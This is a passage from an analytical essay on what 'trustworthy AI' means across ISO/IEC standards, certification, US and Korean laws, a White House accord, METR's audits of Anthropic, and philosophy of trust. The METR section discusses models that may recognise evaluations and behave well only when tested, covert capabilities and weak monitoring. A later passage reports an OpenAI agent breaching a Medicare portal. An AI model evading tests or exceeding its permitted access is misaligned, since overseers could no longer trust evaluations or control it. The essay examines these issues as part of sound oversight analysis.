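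The Recommendation also asks governments to do five things: invest in research, support the infrastructure AI needs, adapt their policies and rules, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. It says they should review their "assessment mechanisms" for AI, but the purpose of the review is to encourage innovation and competition. A government could follow this advice without setting up a body to check diagnostic systems.

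### A definition built on expectations

ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC 22989, their standard on AI terminology, uses nearly the same wording, according to Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison compiled for the standards committee.

The wording originated with an advisory group that met between December 2018 and September 2019. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee responsible for information technology, reports that the group collected contributions on trustworthiness and identified their common elements. This helps explain why the definition is general. It can apply to products, services, technology and data "as well as to organizations". 22989 includes organizations only "in the context of governance", a condition that TS 5723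 omits. Both the diagnostic system and the company could therefore be trustworthy under this definition, for different reasons.

The expectations that count are those of stakeholders. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, quotes the definition of a stakeholder in 22989 as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected. This includes the patient, the hospital's managers, the software company's investors, and people who wrongly believe the software affects them. Their expectations will sometimes conflict, and the definition contains no rule for choosing between them.

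Suppose the managers expect the system to save money by reducing follow-up scans. The company adjusts the software to rate doubtful shadows as harmless, follow-up scans fall by a third, and an auditor confirms the figures. The system has verifiably met the managers' expectations. A defender of the definition could reply that patients are stakeholders too, and they expect the system to find tumours. This reply rules out the worst cases. But if a system has to satisfy every stakeholder, a more cautious version would also fail, because it would disappoint the managers, so somebody has to decide that the patients' expectation matters more.

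The word "expectations" is also ambiguous. If the doctor warns the patient that the software misses one tumour in five, the patient may expect it to miss some, meaning that she predicts it will. She may also expect the company to test its software on women her age, meaning that she thinks it owes her this. A poor system can easily meet the first kind of expectation, but deserving trust depends more on the second. "Reasonable expectations" would therefore have been a better phrase, though somebody would still have to judge which ones are reasonable.

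Requiring trustworthiness to be verifiable brings the definition closer to O'Neill's view that people need evidence to place trust well. But it also excludes some trustworthy people. A doctor who would admit a mistake that nobody else could discover deserves trust partly for that reason, yet her patients cannot verify that she would.

### From expectations to specifications

"Verifiable" means that somebody could check, but the definition doesn't require that anybody has or specify who should. The standards define verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that something has fulfilled specified requirements. According to a note in 22989, verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification".

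The patient expects the system to work for women like her, but an engineer verifies only that it meets the company's specification. If the specification requires the system to find 95% of tumours across all patients, it can pass while doing badly on older women. Validation is a separate check of whether the system meets the requirements for its intended use. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report from 2020, describes verification as confirming that "the system was built right" and validation as confirming that "the right system was built". Even validation depends on someone having listed the right requirements.

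ISO/IEC's technical report *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) is mostly about the properties of AI systems. It surveys threats such as poisoned training data, and ways to improve reliability, security, privacy and other qualities. It defines trust as a user's or other stakeholder's confidence that a product or system "will behave as intended". By the definitions used here, that is closer to reliance than to trust. The ISO/IEC definition also doesn't specify whose intention counts, which matters because the over-optimistic system in the managers' hospital behaves exactly as the company intended.

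Specifying levels of trustworthiness is outside the report's scope, so a company can't pass or fail it. A hospital could use the report to prepare questions for the company, but would have to decide for itself which answers were good enough.

The ISO/IEC standards define accountability in different ways, so a claim that a system is "accountable" under an ISO/IEC definition is unclear unless it specifies which one. TR 24028 defines it as a property that allows people to trace an entity's actions only to that entity. Good logs could provide this for the diagnostic system. A note in 22989 is much closer to Bovens's definition, since it describes one person or entity as accountable to another for something, by particular means and criteria. The later vocabulary, TS 5723, keeps the tracing sense for systems and adds a governance sense, in which individuals or organizations must account for their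 activities and accept responsibility for them.

### What the company's certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which the organization manages its work with AI. A company's certificate might therefore mention a "certified AI management system", which sounds much like a certified AI system.

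According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, the standard requires a policy on AI, commitment from senior managers, processes for managing risk, resources, and controls covering the AI life cycle. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on organizational practices with the EU AI Act, which targets individual systems and product safety. If the company that sold the diagnostic system holds a 42001 certificate, the patient can learn something from it, but little about her scan:

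| What the patient might want to know | What the certificate offers |
|---|---|
| Does the company have a process for dealing with AI risks? | Direct evidence that it had one when the auditors came, if the certificate covers the relevant part of the company |
| Did it test the software on women her age? | Weak evidence, since a good process should have raised the question |
| How many tumours does the software miss? | No figure |
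| Does it work with this hospital's scanners? | No answer |
| Will her doctor overrule a bad rating? | No answer, because the certificate concerns the company and not the hospital |

The first row depends on the certificate's scope, which the company helps to choose. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation*, a guide from the training firm Readynez, points out that a certificate for a narrow advisory service gives no assurance about a wider range of AI products. The hospital should therefore read the scope before relying on the certificate.

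The hospital could get a 42001 certificate too, because the standard also applies to organizations that use AI. This would help a little with the last row by showing that the hospital has a process for supervising its AI systems, but it wouldn't show whether this particular doctor looks carefully at scans the software has rated harmless.

Somebody has to test the product to learn how often it misses tumours. A product certificate can cover such a test if it specifies which version the certifier tested and on which patients. But software changes, and if the company releases a new version every few months, last year's test may provide little information about the version that rated the patient's scan. A well-run company is more likely to notice that a new version misses more tumours. Certifying the organization is therefore a sensible addition to testing the product, but a poor substitute for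 it.

Certifiers have rules against confusing the certification of an organization with the certification of a product. European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* quotes the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which requires "no ambiguity" about what has been certified. An older version, which Bob the QE and Vianna quote in *CB Registration Marks* on a forum for quality managers, forbids putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that might suggest the product conforms.

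The certifiers' advertising is less strict. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* tells organizations that a certificate can help "strengthen confidence in their products, services, and operations". This may be true, and it doesn't claim that the products conform to anything. But a hospital buyer could easily go from confidence in the company to confidence in a product's miss rate, which the certifier may never have examined.

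### Who accredits the certifier

A company can choose its certifier, so the hospital also needs a reason to trust the certifier. Accreditation is meant to provide one. ISO describes it as formal recognition of a certification body by another independent body. According to Readynez, some certifiers offer audits without accreditation, so a 42001 certificate doesn't always come from an accredited certifier.

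ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, nineteen months after 42001, and was the first international standard specifically for the bodies that certify against 42001. IEC (2025) explains that it adds to the general standard for certifiers and supports the competence, consistency and reliability of their work. It covers how long audits should take, follow-up audits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

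Accreditors in several countries now use these rules. In November 2025, the British certifier BSI announced that it was the first body accredited for 42001 by the British accreditor UKAS, in addition to its accreditation from the Dutch accreditor RvA (ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025)). The American accreditor ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026).

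BSI represents the United Kingdom on the ISO/IEC working group on trustworthiness, publishes standards and sells certification. Having all three roles is a good reason for another body to check its audits, though it doesn't show that they are lenient.

That body is also some distance from the software. India's accreditor, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its own documents on the form and fills in its part of a checklist, then NABCB's assessors complete the rest. Document review is presumably only one part of accreditation, but the accreditor mainly examines how the certifier works, and the certifier mainly examines how the company works. The company may be the only one of the three that ever tests the software on a chest scan.

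If BSI certifies the company under its Dutch accreditation, BSI answers to RvA. RvA belongs to European Accreditation, a network of national accreditors that recognize one another's work under a common agreement. EU law provides for one accreditor per member state, officially recognized by the national government. The chain of trust therefore ends with the accreditors, who vouch for one another, and the governments that recognize them. The patient could in principle vote against her government, but she is unlikely to do so over the accreditation of certifiers.

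Every chain of checks, including accreditation, has to end somewhere. It matters more whether anyone further up would learn of a mistake at the bottom. The certifier is a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question the company, judge its answers and withdraw the certificate. This is an advance on the EU expert group's checklist, which organizations complete themselves. But the certifier learns of a missed tumour only if somebody reports it or an auditor finds it in the records. Reinhardt (2023), in *Trust in AI Ethics*, suggests that society may need structures that institutionalize distrust, such as mandatory auditing and monitoring, more than additional trust in AI. Certification falls short of this because companies can choose not to seek it.

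### The four answers

| | OECD AI Principles | ISO/IEC TS 5723 and 22989 | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the definition call trustworthy?** | AI, with no definition of "trustworthy" | Anything that can verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations, including products and organizations | The same broad definition, but the report is about AI systems | The certificate concerns the organization's management of AI, not its products |
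| **Who bears the duties?** | AI actors and governments, without legal force | Nobody, since these texts define terms | Nobody, though engineers can use its methods | The organization that wants the certificate, which could be the company or the hospital |
| **Who produces the evidence, and who checks it?** | AI actors produce it; the OECD names no one to check it | Somebody must be able to check, but the definition doesn't say who | Developers can test their systems, but there is no pass mark | The organization produces it, and a certifier checks it; an accreditor may check the certifier |
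| **Whose trust do the authors seek, and for what purpose?** | Society's, so that AI spreads and trustworthiness becomes a way to compete | In 22989, a broad range of stakeholders should understand AI, adopt it and be able to compare products | Users' and other stakeholders' confidence that systems will behave as intended | Certifiers advertise it as a way to win the confidence of customers, regulators and the public |

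## Laws and commitments that address the developer

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is optional, but three US states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle serious risks. Six companies have also made related promises to the White House. These laws and promises mainly concern the companies' conduct.

Most laws and commitments that address the developer are not presented as frameworks for "trustworthy AI". California's law is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), an earlier set of voluntary commitments by companies, does use the word. But its first commitment was to have people inside and outside each company attack its models to find weaknesses, which is closer to testing a product than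 to assessing the developer.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it made California the first state with a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), such a developer has four main duties:

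- It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments.
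- It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an authority.
- It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers, and it must give them a way to report anonymously.

The state does not approve the framework. The law lists topics the framework must cover, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable, much as it does under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, and no notified body reviews the decision. The law's main contribution is to let the state fine companies that break their published promises.

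When the state enforces a company's own safety framework, the company has a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a public exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. Calvin complained that Anthropic had supplemented its older safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company in a fast-moving field does need some flexibility, but the state has little to enforce if the framework permits almost anything.

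New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the Act as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so being based in California doesn't exempt a company. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and share enforcement with the attorney general.

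New York's legislators first set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company large enough to have these duties, a million dollars is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fines give people little reason to trust it to comply. A published finding that it broke the law might deter it more.

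Illinois went further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to another Morrison Foerster article, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Authorities in California and New York mostly have to wait for the company to report something or an employee to come forward.

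None of the three laws is likely to cover the company that made the patient's diagnostic system, because training software to read chest scans takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. They may cover the developer of the model behind the hospital's language-model assistant, which summarizes referral letters. Suppose the assistant leaves out a line saying that the patient once worked with asbestos, so her doctor takes the shadow on her lung less seriously. That is bad for her, but it isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the developer wouldn't have to report it. The laws are meant to protect the public from much larger accidents.

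### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump described it as "morally binding".

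The Accord is backed only by a moral obligation, so it calls for trust in Baier's sense, not just reliance, from people who may have little reason to give it. If a company ignores its promise, they can feel betrayed, but the Accord gives them no way to penalize the company.

The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor might also start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check, and each company will set its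 own standards.

The signatories did mention trust when discussing the Accord. Basu quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, which is almost the 2020 ISO/IEC definition of trust. The companies have made promises about their own conduct, but Zuckerberg, at least, hopes people will have confidence in the technology.

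### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The full title of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, refers to establishing a foundation for "trust" or "trustworthiness", depending on the English version. The distinction matters in O'Neill's account, but the Act defines neither word. Its stated aims include protecting people's rights and dignity and strengthening the country's competitiveness.

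The duties apply to "AI business operators", the companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. They must tell users when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes AI in medical devices. Companies that supply high-impact AI must also have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, assign people to supervise the system, and document what they have done. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle, as in California.

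Unlike the American laws, the Korean Act would apply to the company that made the diagnostic system. The hospital would probably count as a user, without comparable duties. The patient would be an "affected person", who under the Act should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The EU's AI Act gives her no such right. But the Korean provision is a general principle, and the highest fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

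### METR's review of Anthropic

Auditors will matter more under the Accord and the Illinois law. An October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, gives some idea of what auditors can and can't find out. It covered part of a report by Anthropic on its own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

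Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed a severe kind that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If it has missed one, it thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

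The "very unlikely" judgment is based on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic designed the training to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they don't all fail for the same reason. If two tests each miss one misaligned model in five, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one misaligned model in 25. But if a model can recognize a test and behaves well whenever it does, the two tests together may still miss one in five. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

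Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote METR's response. Their findings concern different things, and outsiders can't check all of them equally well:

| What METR concluded | What it is about | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| As a best guess, the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | The models | Something, by testing the models that Anthropic has released |
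| The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | The company's evidence and reasoning | A good deal, by reading the public version |
| Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested | The company's safeguards | Very little, because the examples behind this conclusion are not public |

The first conclusion is reassuring about July's models, but it rests mainly on their limited capabilities, which have little to do with whether they deserve trust. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which would have to work once models become more capable. A hospital buying a newer model in December should therefore not assume that the finding still applies.

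In the second conclusion, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doesn't mean that METR found the models to be misaligned. Suppose the methods would produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader would then learn very little from a "low" rating. METR therefore had to base its agreement with the rating mainly on its view of what the models could do.

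The third conclusion is about Anthropic's conduct, and readers mostly have to trust METR about it. METR had to trust Anthropic about much of what it read, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the company's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The lack of redactions is to Anthropic's credit. It also makes the criticisms stronger evidence than praise published under the same terms would be, because a company with a veto has little motive to let false criticisms through.

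In its earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. There is no such public record for models that a company uses only internally.

### More access, less to show for it

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that it had begun to let six METR staff use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

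In November, METR published two documents from a high-access project. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers go faster.

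That may well be a good reason, even on safety grounds. But METR now knows more about Anthropic, and METR's readers can check a smaller part of what it knows. They have to rely more on its judgement, particularly since METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR kept the right to disclose when redactions mattered to its conclusions, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

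In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that readers should not place this much trust in METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors in a bank, but Gyges argues that those supervisors have legal authority and METR does not.

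The October review's phrase "far from adequate" is some evidence against the suspicion that METR goes easy on its friends. Friendly reviewers can still share a company's blind spots, though, and Gyges is right about METR's limited authority. METR can question Anthropic and judge its answers, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity. Bovens would count that as a consequence, but a company that expects to be worth trillions might be willing to tolerate it.

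METR's funding creates less of a conflict of interest than that of most auditors. METR wrote its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) for the people who support its work, and it asks the public for donations. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Notified bodies and management-system certifiers in Europe have the same conflict of interest, but they answer to an authority or an accreditor. No one yet oversees the auditors that AI companies are to hire by 31 December.

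As a partial remedy, Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could trust its scientific judgement less. Cotra admits that redactions will limit this, and November's redactions were extensive.

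Cotra also doubts that there is much to audit yet. An accountant checks a company's books against standards the company didn't write. Cotra considers AI companies' claims about losing control of their models too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. Until they do, an auditor can establish whether a company followed its framework but will have trouble judging whether the framework was good enough. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, which leaves limited time to develop better criteria.

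### Why address the developer at all

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to examine the company. A frontier model has no single intended purpose. The same model may summarize referral letters in a hospital, write software in a bank, and do research inside the company that made it. No hospital could test it for all of these uses, and a check at sale would come after the company had already been using the model. METR's progress report similarly calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public.

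Public reports also reveal facts that outsiders would otherwise probably never learn. The security blog notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed at the time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures make Anthropic look worse than a competitor that publishes less, which is an argument for requiring every developer to publish such reports.

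Legal reporting deadlines and whistleblowers can help regulators learn what a company might otherwise delay or withhold. Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June. A 72-hour reporting rule might not have covered that incident, but it gives a company less time to decide whether to delay reporting bad news. An employee can tell a regulator that monitoring was switched off, a fact an auditor might not find in a month. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 treats whistleblower protections as a main part of the bill, alongside companies' reports about themselves.

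The approach also lets a state fine a company that lies about its tests. How much a patient benefits depends on whether the hospital asks its supplier which framework applies, what the latest audit found, and what the auditor was not allowed to publish.

### The four answers

1. **What does the definition call trustworthy?** Mostly nothing, because the American laws and the Accord are about risk, transparency and control. In practice they examine whether a developer keeps its promises and reports its failures. South Korea's Act names trust in its title without defining it.

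2. **Who bears the duties?** The developer, and in the three states mainly developers with more than $500 million in revenue. South Korea adds companies that build products with AI. The hospital has few or no duties under any of these instruments. The Accord's duties are moral ones.

3. **Who produces the evidence, and who checks it?** The developer produces most of it, and employees and incidents may add to it. State authorities can act on what they receive, and from 2028 an independent auditor will examine large developers under the Illinois law. Under the Accord, the company picks the auditor. Readers of METR's reviews depend on METR for whatever Anthropic has redacted.

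4. **Whose trust do the authors seek, and for what purpose?** The state laws seek to prevent catastrophes and inform the public, and they would be useful even to people who trust no AI company. The Accord's signatories want the public's confidence while they press ahead. South Korea's legislators want trust to support both people's rights and a competitive industry, and, like their European counterparts, they don't settle what should happen when a patient's caution slows the industry down.

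## The objection that only people can be trusted

The American state laws regulate AI developers without calling anything trustworthy. The EU expert group, NIST and the OECD all apply the word to AI, and many philosophers think this is a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To trust something, as opposed to relying on it, is to depend on its motives, its commitments or its responsibility for what it does.
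2. AI systems have no motives or commitments of the relevant kind, and bear no responsibility.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.
4. Only something that people can properly trust can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.
5. So AI systems are neither.

Saying that AI systems can't be trustworthy doesn't imply that they are bad, just as a kettle isn't faulty because it can't be honest or dishonest. On this argument, a diagnostic system that finds every tumour is more reliable than one that finds none, but no more trustworthy.

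The word "properly" matters because people obviously do feel trust towards software. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, lists this among the possible replies to the critics, along with the fact that people trust animals and institutions. The critics can accept that people feel this trust. Zholia Alemi's patients trusted her as a psychiatrist, although she had no medical qualification. The patient with the shadow on her lung may trust the diagnostic software just as sincerely, but the critics would call her mistake a deeper one, because software, unlike a psychiatrist, can never deserve trust. Institutions are a harder case for the critics.

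### Metzinger, Bryson and Ryan

Thomas Metzinger raised this objection in the week that his own expert group published its Guidelines. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He nevertheless called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject.

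Metzinger's main worry was political. He argued that good, robust AI helps an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively, and concluded that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing markets, with ethics as decoration. He is right about the effect of better AI. If an insurer used the diagnostic system to find and drop customers with early tumours, greater accuracy would make the patient worse off. But his conclusion about motives doesn't follow, since the group could have been confused about trust.

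The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had rejected trust in AI five months earlier. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what it will do. She argues that AI can't be a person's peer because it is a set of techniques for developing systems. In her summary of the post, *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), she adds that we should build AI for accountability, so that we know who is at fault and don't need trust.

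If "peers" means equals, this is too narrow, since patients trust doctors who know far more than they do. Bryson more likely means members of a society who can enforce its rules on one another. Slides published by the National Academies, which draw on her work, advise citizens not to trust companies or governments either, but to demand transparency and accountability from them.

That would leave the patient with hardly anyone to trust. Knowing who was at fault for a missed tumour would help her get compensation, but on the day of the scan she has to decide whether to go home with only partial information. By Bryson's summary, a paper she wrote with Paul Rauwolf associates trust with just these conditions, partial information and some freedom to choose whom to deal with. So accountability may reduce the patient's need for trust, but it is unlikely to eliminate it.

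Mark Ryan's version is the most careful. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives five components of trust. Applied to the scan, the patient trusts someone to read it if she is confident that they will, believes that they are competent, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and has a view about why they will do it. AI can satisfy the first three. Whether it needs to satisfy the other two depends on the account of trust, and Ryan tests it against three:

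| Account of trust | Why the trusted party is expected to act | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | It doesn't matter, as long as the prediction is good | AI passes, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Out of good will, and because someone is counting on them | AI fails, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | Because they ought to, and would be to blame if they didn't | AI fails, because it can't bear moral responsibility |

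AI passes the rational account, so Ryan needs a reason to reject that account. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but if they know his reasons they don't trust him. Ryan also points out that people sometimes trust parties with a bad record, as when enemies sign a peace treaty. This example is less convincing, because former enemies may have new reasons to keep the peace, and a good prediction would take those into account. The employer example does suggest that trust involves more than prediction, but it won't persuade the minority of philosophers who treat trust as a judgement of low risk and can therefore reject the first premise.

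The affective and normative accounts don't support the objection equally well. Ryan argues that AI can't care about anyone because it doesn't consciously feel anything. But a hospital doesn't either, although its staff do. Taken strictly, this requirement would prevent the patient from trusting the hospital, the software company or the regulator as institutions. The normative account fits institutions better, because a company can take on an obligation and a court can make it pay damages if it breaks that obligation.

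Ryan allows for trust in organizations, and notes that philosophers disagree over whether this is trust in the organization itself or in its members. On either view, the objection is most convincing when it concerns responsibility, because AI systems can't answer for what they do. Organizations can, as people can, so the claim that only people can be trusted is slightly overstated.

Durán and Pozzi separate the claim that trusting AI is impossible from the claim that it is undesirable. Bryson fears that companies will escape liability by blaming a system's autonomy. DeCamp and Tilburt, whom Durán and Pozzi also discuss, fear that talk of trust in AI will make people trust doctors less, because software may sometimes be more accurate. Both fears could be justified even if the argument for impossibility failed.

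### Trust as not asking questions

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen rejects the first premise. Nguyen argues that besides trust in agents there is another kind, which is to stop questioning whether something can perform its function. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it will hold. People talk about trusting their cars or calendars in the same way. This kind of trust differs from mere reliance, since a nervous climber may rely on the same rope while worrying about it the whole way up.

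On this view, a trustworthy diagnostic system is presumably one that people can safely stop questioning. That is an awkward goal for a policy framework, since the EU's Guidelines and its AI Act both call for human oversight. A patient can safely trust the system in Nguyen's sense only if her doctor keeps questioning it, because a doctor who has stopped may send her home without looking closely at the scan.

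Durán and Pozzi discuss a related proposal by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, in which a doctor moves from reliance to "simple trust" when she stops monitoring the system. They object that people can rely on something without monitoring it and still not trust it. Most people have never checked the floor of their office, for example, but it seems odd to say they trust it more than a colleague whose work they sometimes check.

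### A separate notion for machines

Other defenders of the phrase accept that software has no good will but argue that it can be trustworthy without it. They distinguish trust in people from trust in AI, but hold that both require reliability and something more, and that both apply when people are vulnerable and uncertain. In people, that something more is something like good will or a sense of obligation, while in AI systems it is a set of ethically important features, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

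This answers the charge of nonsense, because nobody who uses the word this way is attributing feelings to a machine. The word is also convenient because it can cover all seven of the EU's requirements, including those on discrimination, oversight and redress, whereas "reliable" suggests good results in tests.

But "trustworthy" may not be the right word for software. Suppose a doctor promises to phone a patient with her results, and the hospital's phones fail. A doctor with a sense of obligation will find another way to reach her. A company can build fairness into software and somebody can measure it, but if the hospital's patients change, the software may become unfair and do nothing to correct itself. The patient's assurance then comes from whoever keeps testing it. Defenders of the term can define it as they like, but a hospital leaflet about "trustworthy AI" probably won't include the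 definition, and patients will read the word in its ordinary sense.

### Obligations without a mind

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that AI systems can have obligations. On their account, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to fulfil its obligations, and things can acquire obligations from their functions. A heart, for example, is supposed to pump blood. An AI system has the function its designers intended. It may also get a function from its history, if systems of its kind continue to exist because earlier ones did something useful.

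One of their examples is close to the patient's case. A company designs a diagnostic system that can't recognize the simplest tumours. The system works as designed, but it is a poor diagnostic system because such systems exist to recognize tumours. Simion and Kelp therefore let the historical function override the design. This is an attractive feature of their account, because a company can't make a bad product trustworthy by writing an undemanding specification, though it could verify the product that way under the ISO/IEC definitions.

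Simion and Kelp also offer a reason for the frameworks' lists of characteristics, which otherwise look rather arbitrary. A property belongs on the list if a system needs it to fulfil the obligations that come from its function. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system need not be very explainable to patients, they argue, because few patients could understand the explanation. A patient's doctor might still need an explanation, though, to decide when to overrule the system.

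Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that the account works well for cancer diagnosis but doubts that it extends to other AI systems. One problem case is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories, and it would then seem to count as trustworthy on the account.

Replying to their critics in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that the recommender would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly kills on the boss's orders and is to that extent a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms govern how people should use the recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

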